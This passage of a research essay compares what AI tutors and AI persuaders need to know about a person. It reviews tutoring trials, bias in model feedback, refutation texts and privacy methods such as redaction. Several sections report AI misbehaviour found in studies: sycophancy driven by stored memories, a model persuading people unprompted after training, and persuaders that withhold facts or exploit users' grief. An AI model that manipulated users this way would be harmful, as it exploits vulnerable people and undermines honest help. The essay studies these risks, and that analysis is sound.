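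However, this method uses only whether each answer was right. If the nurse writes that she would need a blood test before taking another tablet, the program records only that her answer was wrong. A language model can recognize the belief behind the error and correct it, but it usually keeps no separate estimate of her knowledge. What it has inferred about her is implicit in the conversation and the model's activations, so it is hard to check whether the inference is right or whether it affects the next explanation.

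Being good at a subject doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) points out that solving a problem is a different task from predicting how a particular student will answer it, including any mistakes.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of language-model tutoring. Only 20 built an explicit learner model, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. The paper also cites a benchmark by Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou in which models' teaching changed little in response to information about a student's errors or skills. A tutor can therefore have a detailed profile of each student and still teach them all in much the same way, just as GPT-4 barely tailored its political messages.

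### Matching help to knowledge, and teaching to "learning styles"

*The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (Kurt VanLehn, 2011) compared several kinds of tutoring with no tutoring. On average, human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations, programs that gave feedback on each step of a solution by 0.76, and programs that judged only the final answer by 0.31. If a student goes from 3x = 12 to x = 9, a step-by-step program can point out that the student subtracted 3 instead of dividing by it. But step-by-step programs also give more feedback in total, so better information about the student may not explain the whole difference.

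VanLehn doubted that detailed diagnosis was the reason human tutors did well. Tutors usually knew which skills their students lacked but seldom knew about specific misconceptions. He cited experiments on algebra in which reteaching the correct method worked as well as addressing the student's error.

Evidence for adapting the *amount* of help is stronger. Beginners often learn more by studying worked solutions than by attempting the same problems. More advanced students can do better with the problems, because explanations of things they already know take up attention. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named this the expertise reversal effect in 2003. *A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff et al., 2025) pooled 60 experiments and found that with more help, beginners learned about 0.5 standard deviations more, while knowledgeable students learned about 0.4 less.

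These figures allow a rough estimate of the value of a learner model that records only whether each student is a beginner. In a class where half the students are beginners, giving extra help only to them would beat giving it to everyone by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

Kalyuga and John Sweller tested a finer adjustment in 2005, with an algebra tutor that used quick tests to decide how much guidance to give. They paired each student whose instruction adapted to these tests with another who received the same instruction regardless of their own answers. Students whose instruction followed their own progress gained more. Because both members of each pair saw the same material, the advantage must have come from matching it to the student. The replay experiment suggested earlier would apply the same design to persuasion.

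Matching lessons to a student's "learning style", such as using pictures for "visual" learners and words for "verbal" ones, has a much weaker record. Harold Pashler and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, argued that evidence for the idea would have to show visual learners learning more from pictures and verbal learners learning more from words. They found almost no well-designed studies with that pattern and several that contradicted it. Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, pooled 21 studies and found an average advantage of 0.31 standard deviations for matched lessons. But only about a quarter of the outcomes showed the required pattern, and they judged the benefit too small and infrequent, and the studies too weak, to justify the cost.

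The two literatures suggest that a tutor should adapt to what students can already do, and that asking which format they prefer is a poor substitute for testing them.

### Language-model tutors without a learner profile

The best-known trials of language-model tutors tested the tutor as a whole. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey during maths practice. Access to an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but those students later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than a control group that had practised with a textbook and notes. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm, but its users still learned no more than the control group.

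The researchers gave the hint-giving version the solution to each problem and advice on common mistakes. These notes describe students in general, much as the writer of a good generic message anticipates readers' objections. Neither version had a profile of the individual student, so the trial shows the value of instructions and teaching notes, not of a learner model.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger benefit in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic with a GPT-4 tutor and another in an active class, where students worked on problems together. Students learned 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations more with the tutor, which responded to their questions but had no profile of them. Because students using the tutor also worked alone and at their own pace, the study can't isolate the benefit of individual replies.

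In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari randomly assigned 274 people to receive no hints, hints written by a human tutor, or hints written by ChatGPT. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the difference between the two hint groups was not significant. The hints were written for each problem without using the student's replies, so this is evidence that generic help can teach.

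Two other trials combined a model with human tutors. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tested a system that suggests replies to tutors during live sessions, in a trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 students. Students whose tutors had access were 4 percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, in chats with pupils at five UK secondary schools. After these chats, pupils solved 66.2% of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after chats with human tutors alone.

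Neither trial varied what the tutor knew about the student. The LearnLM trial was also small, with 165 pupils, and the same human tutors worked with and without the model. They may have copied its methods in sessions without it, which would have made the difference look smaller.

Results at scale are more modest. In a two-year trial by Philip Oreopoulos and Chloe Low (2026), 18 middle schools used Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in daily maths sessions. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), by Asher, Cao and Carvalho, reports that the tutor raised standardized test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as Khan Academy practice without generative AI. Students used the tutor in 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. The trial tested access to the tutor, and even an excellent learner model would have had little effect if students rarely opened the chat.

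How students use the AI may also matter more than the information it has about them. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave randomly chosen undergraduates off-the-shelf AI while they studied a new topic and wrote an essay. Access raised their scores on a test taken without AI, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the overall gain, because more motivated students may have been more likely to use the AI as a tutor.

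Most of these trials used GPT-4 or other models that are now several generations old, and newer models may adapt better. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no detectable difference between studies of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the tasks rarely required the stronger model.

### The same tutor with and without a learner model

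*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to isolating the effect of a learner model. It analyses 770 students who took a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Everyone had the same lectures and the same GPT-4o tutor, which was told to withhold answers until students had made a real effort. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem for a random half of the students, while the rest worked through a fixed order from easy to hard.

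The algorithm used the number of serious attempts each student needed to solve a problem. To count them, a language model read the student's successive programs and counted only changes to the logic, ignoring typos and spacing. Knowledge tracing based on right and wrong answers would have failed here, because students rarely solved a problem on the first try but had to solve it before moving on.

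The algorithm then estimated how many attempts the student would need on a standard problem, how low that number could eventually fall, and how fast. If s is the current number, c the lowest it can reach, τ the student's learning speed and a the difficulty of the next problem (from 0 to 3), the prediction is

new s = c + (s − c) × exp(−τ(1.2 + a))

For example, a hypothetical student might need four attempts now, could eventually need one, and has a learning speed of 0.2. The formula predicts that an easy problem would reduce the four attempts to about 3.4, and a very hard one to about 2.3. The hardest problem would always look best by this measure, so the algorithm was instead designed to keep the difficulty close to the student's current level. If a student needed many more attempts than predicted, the algorithm gave more weight to estimates with slower learning.

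Students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. The groups didn't differ significantly in the number of problems completed, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and used the chatbot more productively. The learner model may therefore have helped mostly by keeping students working. The gain was 0.215 standard deviations for beginners and close to zero for students with Python experience, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests this difference could be due to chance (P ≈ 0.13).

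The trial leaves some doubt about whether the order of problems had to fit the individual student, because the adaptive group also got harder problems on average, which might have helped anyone. Chung and colleagues argue against this explanation by citing a pilot study in which difficulty was random and had no significant effect. But that analysis covered only 28 students, and its best estimate was a gain of 0.417 standard deviations per level of difficulty. At that rate, problems about a third of a level harder would explain the whole result. A trial would settle the question if it gave some students the order that the algorithm had chosen for someone else, as Kalyuga and Sweller did.

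A tutor can also adapt to a single mistake. Asher and colleagues had 400 American adults write equations for fencing problems, with help from Gemini 3.5 Flash. One problem described a rectangular dog yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate. The intended answer was 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, and a participant might write x + 2y = 500. After each answer, participants got one of four kinds of feedback:

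| Feedback | Information about the participant's answer | Average session |
|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | Whether it was right | 6.8 minutes |
| Generic explanation | Whether it was right | 6.8 minutes |
| Generic explanation plus an account of the person's own error | The specific error | 7.3 minutes |
| Guiding questions from a chatbot | The specific error and every later reply | 13.3 minutes |

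Adding an explanation of the person's own error to the generic explanation had no detectable benefit. Since both groups saw the same generic text, this comparison comes close to measuring what personalization adds to teaching. With about 100 people per group, however, a gain of up to a quarter of a standard deviation remains possible. The added explanation may also have been redundant, because participants could already compare their equation with the correct one.

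The guiding questions raised scores on problems like those participants had practised by 0.24 standard deviations compared with the two kinds of explanation. This result is only just significant (P = 0.048), and the other test questions showed no detectable benefit. It is also unclear how much the chatbot's adaptation contributed, because its students spent nearly twice as long and got extra practice. A fixed series of simpler questions might have worked as well.

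The experiment also shows why tutoring trials need tests. Participants rated feedback with explanations as more helpful than feedback that gave only the correct answer, but explanations did not significantly improve their scores. Student ratings can mislead in the same way as ratings of persuasiveness.

A third comparison, *TutorLLM* (2025), was too small to be informative. It tested a tutor that combines knowledge tracing with retrieval of course material. Students using the tutor averaged 74.5 on their tests, against 72.0 and 72.8 for students using two other language-model systems, and final exam scores did not differ significantly (P = 0.462). Judging from the published statistics, only about 30 students took part. If the general chatbot used for comparison also lacked retrieval, even a large difference could not have been attributed to knowledge tracing alone.

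Other work tests richer profiles on simulated students. *Teaching According to Students' Aptitude* (2025), for example, gives a tutor information about a student's persona, past work and likely forgetting, and uses GPT-4o-mini to simulate the students. A simulated student may "learn" from a good explanation in ways a real one wouldn't, so such results can't show that the profile helps real students learn.

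### What happens when a model is told who the student is

School profiles often include facts that are weak evidence of what a student knows about the current topic. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested what models do with such facts. They had four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, comment on 600 essays by eighth-grade students, then comment on the same essays again with one sentence added about the writer, such as "The student is Black / African American."

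For each attribute, the researchers found the 20 words that most distinguished the comments and measured how often they appeared:

| Attribute stated | Share of these words without it | Increase in percentage points | Typical change in the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 3.8 | More on spelling and grammar, less on argument |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 | More simplifying, less on reasoning |
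| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 | More encouragement, less detailed criticism |
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 | More praise and personal experience, less on evidence |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 | More on culture, family and correct English |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 | More on feelings and empathy, less on evidence |

The increases probably overstate the effect somewhat, because Tan and colleagues chose the words from the same comments in which they counted them. But the pattern was similar across models, and the examples are clear. One comment on an essay attributed to an Asian student said that capitalizing "I" would show "self-respect".

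A student who is learning English may want help with grammar, but the essay already showed the model which grammatical mistakes the student had made. The label added only an assumption about which mistakes mattered, and it drew attention away from weaknesses in the argument. Names associated with a race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels.

Bias also appears when models choose how difficult an explanation should be. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) tested nine models on more than 17,000 explanations and found the strongest bias for income and disability, and the weakest for gender and race. If a model simplifies explanations for students because they have low incomes, it may hold back the strong ones, as the expertise reversal effect predicts.

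Neither study measured what students learned, so the harm to learning is likely but unproven. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) tried to measure how personal histories affect the learning of facts, and found that learners learned facts less accurately from personalized teachers than from standard ones. However, the learners were small language models, which may be easier to mislead than people.

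### Which information a tutor needs

A tutor needs evidence of what the student can already do, because help that suits a beginner can slow down someone more advanced. A rough estimate may be enough to start with, and the student's own work is the best source for it. The Taipei algorithm relied mainly on records of students' work, although the paper also mentions a survey taken before the course. A tutor also needs to know practical things, such as which language the student reads and whether they can see a diagram. The tutor can ask about these directly, and "needs large print" is more useful to know than "has a disability".

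Tutors can work without knowing a student's race, gender, income or learning style. None of the successful trials depended on this information, and the feedback studies suggest that stating a student's demographics can make teaching worse. The evidence on diagnosing individual misconceptions is mixed. Addressing the student's own error did no better than generic teaching in the algebra experiments that VanLehn reviewed or in the fencing trial, but both used short mathematical tasks with one correct method. A patient with a false belief about her medicine may be less able than these students to find the error by comparing two answers.

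Interests are a more promising kind of personal information. In a 2013 trial with 145 ninth-grade students, Candace Walkington rewrote algebra problems to fit each student's interests, such as sports or music. Those students solved the problems faster and more accurately than students who got the standard versions. Knowing a student's interests may make practice easier or more engaging, though a tutor can teach algebra without it.

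None of the trials described here tested whether a language-model tutor teaches people better when it remembers them from earlier sessions or has a description of their personality. Evidence about lasting effects is also scarce. Only one of the 88 studies Adak and colleagues examined met their standard for testing delayed memory or transfer to new material.

A trial could test whether a tutor's memory of past work helps students by giving the same tutor to three groups. The tutor would have each student's own record in the first group, the record of a classmate with similar grades in the second, and no record in the third. If students learned as much with a classmate's record as with their own, knowing their general level would be enough. If they learned as much with no record, the tutor was probably getting the information it needed from their answers. Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard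 deviations would take about 700 students per group, and a test several weeks later would show whether any gain had lasted.

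## Which facts about a person tutors and persuaders both use

If the retired nurse mentions that she has used warfarin, a tutor can use that to decide what to leave out of an explanation of apixaban, and a drug company's chatbot can use it to decide which rival product to argue against. The table compares eight kinds of information in this way. "Personal vulnerability" means anything that makes someone easier to pressure, such as grief, debt or loneliness. The last two columns rate the evidence that using the information about an individual improves the result.

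| Information | A tutor's use | A persuader's use | Evidence for teaching | Evidence for persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Choose words the student knows | Choose words that are clear and sound familiar | Strong for being understood, little on learning | No separate test found |
| Prior knowledge | Decide how much help to give | Pick facts that are new to the person, or exploit gaps | Strong | Suggestive |
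| Specific misconception | Correct it | Correct it if it prevents agreement, leave it if it helps | Mixed | Conversations that use it work well, but no separate test found |
| Current opinion and reasons | Find the premise behind a wrong conclusion | Answer the objection that matters most | Limited | Strong, for a small gain |
| Goals | Choose examples and exercises worth doing | Present the position as a way to reach the goal | Limited | Mixed |
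| Emotion | Notice frustration and change the task | Choose the tone and the moment | Limited | Weak |
| Group identity | Little, beyond practical needs such as language | Appeal to the group's values | None, and labels can make feedback worse | Mostly no gain |
| Personal vulnerability | Slow down, or suggest other help | Press when resistance is low | No trial found | No trial found |

### One remark about vaccines

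Suppose the nurse's neighbour tells a chatbot that COVID-19 vaccines can't be safe because companies developed them so quickly. Speed alone doesn't make a vaccine unsafe, so his argument needs another premise, which he hasn't stated. He might believe one of three things:

- **The companies skipped stages of testing.** In fact they overlapped the stages, and the main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine had about 44,000 participants.
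- **The technology was new in 2020.** Research on mRNA vaccines had begun decades earlier.
- **A few months of testing can't reveal side effects that take years to appear.** This was a fair point in 2020, though researchers have since collected years of data.

A tutor has to find out which premise he holds, because the history of mRNA research won't help someone who thinks the companies skipped trials. A persuader has to find out for the same reason, since rebutting a premise he doesn't hold leaves his objection standing. If u is his remark and m is the missing premise, both need P(m | u), the probability of each premise given what he said. Both then look for the reply r with the highest expected value:

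Σ P(m | u) × V(r, m)

The tutor and the persuader use the same estimate of what the person believes. They differ in V, which is the improvement in his understanding for the tutor and the change in his willingness to get vaccinated for the persuader.

With invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three premises, a reply that rebuts only the first would address his actual premise half the time. Asking "What do you think they left out?" might let the chatbot identify his premise 90% of the time, a gain of 40 percentage points for either a tutor or a persuader. Education researchers have begun to automate this step. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026), for example, uses a language model to write a hypothesis about a student's misconception, then matches it to known ones.

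A chatbot could also let people choose their own questions, so that it doesn't have to infer their concerns. *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* imitated an earlier chatbot that did this, grouping its information under five questions, including whether the vaccine had been rushed. Alternatively, a long enough reply could answer all three premises.

The tutor and the persuader may still use their estimate differently. If the neighbour is worried about long-term effects, a good tutor will admit that nobody had long-term data in 2020 and then explain what later data showed. A persuader who only wants him vaccinated might do better to emphasize the 44,000 participants and avoid mentioning long-term effects.

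His opinion also might not depend on the reason he gave. If his real reason is distrust of drug companies, correcting his beliefs about testing could teach him the facts without persuading him. *Communicating about COVID-19 vaccine development and safety* tested a timeline of how the mRNA vaccines were developed, in a survey of 1,075 Americans in March 2021. Reading it did not significantly increase people's intention to get vaccinated. But everyone in the timeline group read the same timeline, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on people whose main objection was speed.

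### Refutation texts

Teachers have long used refutation texts, which state a common misconception, say that it is wrong, and explain the correct idea. *Debunking myths in medical education* argues that giving learners the right answer isn't enough, because they also need to compare it with their own idea and see where that idea fails. A refutation text puts the two ideas side by side, which makes the conflict hard to miss.

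*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with 10,265 participants. The studies compared refutation texts with ordinary texts on the same content. The effects below are the advantage of refutation texts in scores measured after reading, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of refutation | 95% confidence interval |
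|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 67 | +0.37 | 0.26 to 0.47 |
| Inaccurate beliefs | 10 | −0.38 | −0.55 to −0.21 |
| Positive attitudes | 7 | +0.08 | −0.12 to 0.28 |
| Positive emotions | 7 | +0.24 | −0.33 to 0.82 |
| Negative emotions | 7 | −0.04 | −0.32 to 0.23 |

An effect of 0.37 means that the average reader of a refutation text held more accurate beliefs than about 64% of people who read an ordinary text. Adjusting for prior beliefs gave similar effects of 0.36 for accurate beliefs and −0.31 for inaccurate ones. The texts had no detectable effect on attitudes, but seven studies are too few to rule out a modest one. This fits the vaccine timeline, since people can learn a fact without changing their view of what it supports.

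Results vary between studies, which the average doesn't show. *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* found that medical students learned no more from refutation texts than from standard ones. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an earlier experiment in which refutation texts corrected teachers' misconceptions about education, but the effects disappeared within a month. The teachers' intention to use methods based on those misconceptions didn't change.

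Writing a refutation text requires audience modelling but not personalization, because the writer needs to know which mistakes are common but not which readers make them. Danielson and colleagues found about the same benefit in samples that excluded people whose beliefs were already accurate (0.36) as in samples that didn't (0.38). This is only weak evidence that the text needn't match the reader, because researchers choose common misconceptions, and most people in the unscreened samples may have held them.

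Matching the text to the individual may help more when beliefs are stubborn. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, cite an experiment with teachers in which refutations that addressed each person's earlier answers changed more beliefs than generic refutations did. In their own trial, 375 adults rated their belief in psychological myths, such as that people use only 10% of their brains, and explained why they believed the one they rated highest. Some then discussed that myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet over three rounds, some read a textbook-style passage about it, and others chatted with the model about something unrelated.

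The discussion reduced belief more than the passage did, both immediately and after ten days. By two months the two were equally effective, and both still reduced belief more than the unrelated chat. In the Levers study, conversation's advantage over a single message also faded within a month. Both the discussion and the passage addressed the person's own misconception, so the early advantage must have come from something else, such as the person's stated reasons, the live replies or the extra attention.

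### The case that overlap defeats separation

Corbett and Tangen built their tutor by adapting the software that Costello and colleagues had used to argue people out of conspiracy theories. They changed the instructions but still gave the model each person's belief, how strongly they held it, and their reasons for it. A rule against using people's reasons to change their minds would have blocked both the tutor and the original software.

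The best argument that persuasion and tutoring can't be separated is that both depend on knowing what someone believes and why. These are the facts most likely to help a persuader, and a tutor needs them to correct a misunderstanding. A model that may use them to tutor can also use them to persuade. Barring it from using them would keep it from telling, for example, whether someone is mistaken about how a technology was tested or about how old it is.

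The argument is right about which facts matter most, but it can make them seem more useful than they have proved to be. Giving models people's opinions and reasons in advance added less than half a point in the Levers study, and explaining each person's own error had no detectable benefit in the fencing trial. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave some tutors a wrong diagnosis of the student's misconception, and the success rate barely changed.

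That experiment used five small open models as tutors and GPT-5-mini as the student, so it is weak evidence about how people learn. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered regardless of what the tutor said. The success rate also depended on how success was measured. In another of the paper's experiments, students were counted as solving a new problem after 42.1% of dialogues when a program required an exact match to the expected answer, but after 81.3% when a language model judged whether they had understood. Lee and colleagues note that giving real struggling students a wrong diagnosis would be unsafe.

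Persuasion can also succeed without a good estimate of the other person. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader tries to get another player to choose proposal A over B and C. The other player lacks four of the nine relevant facts and at first prefers C. Learning two particular missing facts would make the player prefer A, but learning all four would make them prefer B. The persuader therefore has to find out what the player knows and values, reveal the two useful facts and withhold the other two.

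OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, was bad at finding out what its listener knew and valued. It first played against a program that responded only to relevant facts. The model won 65% of games when it could see the program's knowledge and values, but 6% when it had to ask about them, compared with 29% for human persuaders. Yet it won 43% of games against people who chose according to their own preferences. It couldn't see those preferences, and it mostly stated a lot of facts, asking about the person's knowledge or values less than once per game on average.

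When o3 could see people's knowledge and preferences, it won 94% of games. But this figure and the one it is compared with come from only 23 and 18 games, and the difference is no longer significant when the researchers include games they had excluded. If the difference is real, this information about people is more useful to a persuader who can gain by hiding facts than the Levers study would suggest.

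Unlike the persuader, a tutor with the same estimate would fill in all four gaps, and the player would choose B. A rule requiring the model to mention facts against its own position would therefore restrict the persuader without hindering the tutor. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a ban on a stored profile, because someone would have to decide which facts are relevant.

### What a tutor can do without

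The case for separating tutoring from persuasion is stronger for facts about group identity, personality and vulnerability. The tutoring trials in the previous section worked without these facts, and naming a student's race or disability changed the feedback in ways that probably made it worse. A developer could keep this information from a tutor without making it much worse at teaching.

Judging by the trials of demographic and personality data, the average effect on persuasion would probably be small too. But a small average can hide serious harm to the few people least able to resist manipulation. Suppose 2% of users have recently lost a partner, and a chatbot that exploits their grief can move their opinions by an extra 20 points. The average across all users would rise by only 0.4 points, about as much as personal data added in the Levers study.

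A tutor sometimes needs to know how a vulnerability affects a person. A patient who has just received a frightening diagnosis may not be able to take in a long explanation. The tutor can help by keeping its answers short and checking what she has understood. To do this, it needs to know that she is overwhelmed, but it doesn't need to know why.

### Motivation and emotion

Emotion is harder to withhold, because good tutors respond to it. Asher and colleagues point out that a tutor has to change its approach when a student gets stuck or frustrated. The tutor often has little evidence of either, since most student messages in the Khanmigo trial were one or two words long.

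Sidney D'Mello, Art Graesser and colleagues tested this adaptation in 2010 with AutoTutor, a conversational tutoring program. One version detected boredom, confusion and frustration from students' faces, posture and replies, and responded with support. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from this version than from the ordinary one, especially as they spent longer with it, so hiding emotion from a tutor could harm beginners most.

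A persuader can use the same signals for a different purpose. If the nurse's replies become short late in the evening, a tutor might suggest stopping, while a sales chatbot might ask for a decision before she can think it over. A developer could let the model use a person's emotions to adjust pace, difficulty and encouragement, but not to choose which claims to make or when to ask for a commitment. Encouragement doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive, since adding warmth to the plain assistant in the flood-barrier trial made it less persuasive.

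When an AI tutor tries to motivate a student, even its goals overlap with a persuader's. A tutor that convinces a bored student that algebra is worth practising has changed an attitude, and may have done so by appealing to the student's hopes of becoming an engineer. The tutor is then also a persuader, and it would do both jobs worse if it didn't know the student's goals. The relevant safeguard is that the student shares the tutor's aim and can see what it is trying to do.

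### Whether training for one task changes the other

If persuasion and teaching depend on the same skill, training a model for one should change how well it does the other. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. An experiment could train a model to persuade or to track beliefs and then measure how much its students learn, or train one to tutor and then measure how far it changes people's opinions.

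The nearest evidence comes from negotiation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model to reason explicitly about what the other side was thinking, and the model became a stronger negotiator. Skill at tracking beliefs can therefore help a model influence people's decisions. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would lead others to hold particular beliefs. They succeeded with both true and false beliefs, but more often when no deception was involved. The same ability may therefore serve both honest and dishonest purposes.

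Training a model to persuade might not teach it to understand people. *ToMAP* (2025) rewards a model for how far each argument shifts a simulated listener's attitude, and the model could earn that reward with arguments that work on anyone. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), models trained against one simulated listener also became more persuasive with others, partly by including more information. Including more information could also help a tutor, but it could overwhelm a beginner.

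Persuasion training could also change what a model tries to do. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of harmless persuasion. The model then tried to persuade people more often without being asked, in every topic category except controversial ones. A tutor trained this way might argue for a conclusion when it should be helping the student work it out.

*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on students' misconceptions. A model trained to imitate one student's mistakes became worse at solving problems correctly, but a model trained as a tutor, to recognize the mistakes of a whole population, did not. Training a tutor to recognize false beliefs therefore needn't damage its own knowledge, but nobody measured whether the training also made the tutor more persuasive.

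A direct test would start with four copies of the same model. Researchers would train one to change opinions, one to identify what people believe, and one to improve students' scores on later tests. The fourth would get the same amount of training on ordinary conversation. All four would then teach one set of people and try to persuade another, on topics absent from training. Before each conversation, participants would privately answer questions about their beliefs, so the researchers could check how accurately each model estimated those beliefs.

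If the copy trained to persuade also became better at identifying beliefs and at teaching, persuasion and teaching would probably share a skill. If it became more persuasive without getting better at identifying beliefs, it had probably learned to use stronger general arguments, and the researchers could check this by counting the facts it stated.

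## Hiding user information from the model

A developer can try to keep a model from using information about the user, without retraining it, by changing the model's input. The developer can turn off the chatbot's memory, delete personal details from messages, have another model rewrite the messages first, pass on only the facts that a task needs, or add an instruction to disregard personal facts. But the model still has to read a question to answer it, and the question itself contains clues about the person asking.

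### One question about metformin

Suppose a user writes, "I'm 58, a nurse, with kidney disease; explain how metformin is dosed." Adults taking metformin for type 2 diabetes often start on 500 milligrams once or twice a day and work up to about 2,000 milligrams a day. But the kidneys clear metformin from the body, so someone with kidney disease may need a lower dose or a different drug. Prescribers usually go by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. US prescribing information advises against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45, and rules the drug out below 30.

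The table gives invented examples of what each method might do to her message.

| Method | What the model receives | What the explanation could lose |
|---|---|---|
| No memory or profile | The full message | Facts from earlier chats, such as her last eGFR result |
| Deleting details | "I'm [age], a [job], with [illness]; explain how metformin is dosed." | The kidney limits and the professional level |
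| Rewriting | "How is metformin dosed in adults with reduced kidney function?" | The professional level, and the kidney limits too if the rewriter hides health |
| Instruction to disregard personal facts | The full message and the instruction | Anything the model disregards, possibly including her illness |
| Releasing what the task needs | "Explain to a clinician how metformin is dosed in kidney disease." | Little, if the filter chooses well |

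Hiding her illness from the model is the most serious omission, because the standard dose could be too high for her. A good general answer would mention the kidney limits anyway, but she would have to notice that they applied to her. The model would also have less reason to ask for her eGFR, which it needs for a specific answer.

If the model doesn't know she is a nurse, it might spend a paragraph defining eGFR. It might also leave out details she could use. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave less complete answers to users presented as laypeople than to those presented as physicians. A developer could replace "nurse" with "use clinical terms". This keeps the useful part of the fact, but the phrase is still a clue to her job. Her age matters least, because laboratories use age to calculate eGFR, and a model that has the result gains little from knowing that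 she is 58.

### Turning off memory

Chatbots with memory commonly add a list of stored facts to the start of each new conversation. These facts can affect answers to unrelated questions. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user who liked elegant tableware asked what to pack for a camping trip with a dog. GPT-4.1 suggested stylish pet bowls to match the tableware.

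*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 pairs of invented memories and questions. When the memories were irrelevant to the question, they distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases. When the memories contained the user's beliefs, the median sycophancy rate was about 97%, and turning memory off reduced it substantially. These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases likely to cause failures and counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad.

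Turning memory off also removes helpful facts, but partial knowledge of a user has drawbacks too. *The Severance Problem* (2026) found that assistants with memory identified fewer of the personal facts they were missing than assistants with no personal context did. Memory also raised the rate of hallucination, or making things up, from 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%. An assistant that has "kidney disease" on file might therefore be less likely to ask the nurse for her eGFR. *Remembered as Brief* found that a stored style preference could cause later answers to omit safety information, so a note that she likes short replies might lead the assistant to leave out the kidney warning.

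None of these tests measured attribute inference. Turning memory off doesn't change what a model can infer from the current message.

### Deleting identifying details

Redaction software replaces details such as names, places, ages and jobs with a label or a blank. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft's Azure redaction tool on 426 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the writers' attributes correctly from the original text and 66.3% after redaction. The redacted texts were also hard to read, scoring 0.38 out of 1 for readability and 0.47 for keeping the original meaning in a separate test with 50 people.

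Redaction can fail because it treats each detail separately. In one of the paper's examples, a commenter says they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. Deleting "25" doesn't hide their age if the iPhone detail remains, because anyone can work it out from the phone's release date.

That experiment measured the quality of the text. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, instead measured the quality of a chatbot's answers. They took 315 real chatbot requests that contained personal details, began with the most heavily censored version of each, and restored details step by step until GPT-4o judged the answer as good as the answer to the original.

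GPT-5 needed only 5.7% of the details intact. The researchers could make another 8.6% vaguer and delete the remaining 85.7%. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, needed 69.7% intact. In one of the two sets of requests, other models could recover a person's job 85.4% of the time before these changes and 8.0% afterwards. For location, the rate fell from 89.8% to 2.2%.

These results may overstate the protection, because the models had to recover the exact words. A guess of "hospital worker" would not match "nurse", but it could be close enough for a persuader. The results also show only what is possible when each new answer can be checked against the answer to the uncensored message, which means the model has already received everything. When models had to decide in advance which details to hide, they mostly revealed more than necessary, and sometimes hid so much that the answer got worse.

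Deletion could also be unsafe for the nurse despite a high average, because "kidney disease" could easily be among the few details that have to stay. The same experiment included multiple-choice questions on medicine and law, and GPT-5 did not need 97.1% of the sensitive details across both subjects. But the researchers had kept only questions that all nine models answered correctly five times in a row. A patient's question about her own dose comes without answer options, and her message may mention her illness only once.

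### Having another model rewrite the message

Staab and colleagues also developed a method that uses a model's ability to guess attributes to hide them:

1. One model guesses the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used.
2. A second model rewrites the text to remove or blur those clues, for example by changing "my husband" to "my partner".
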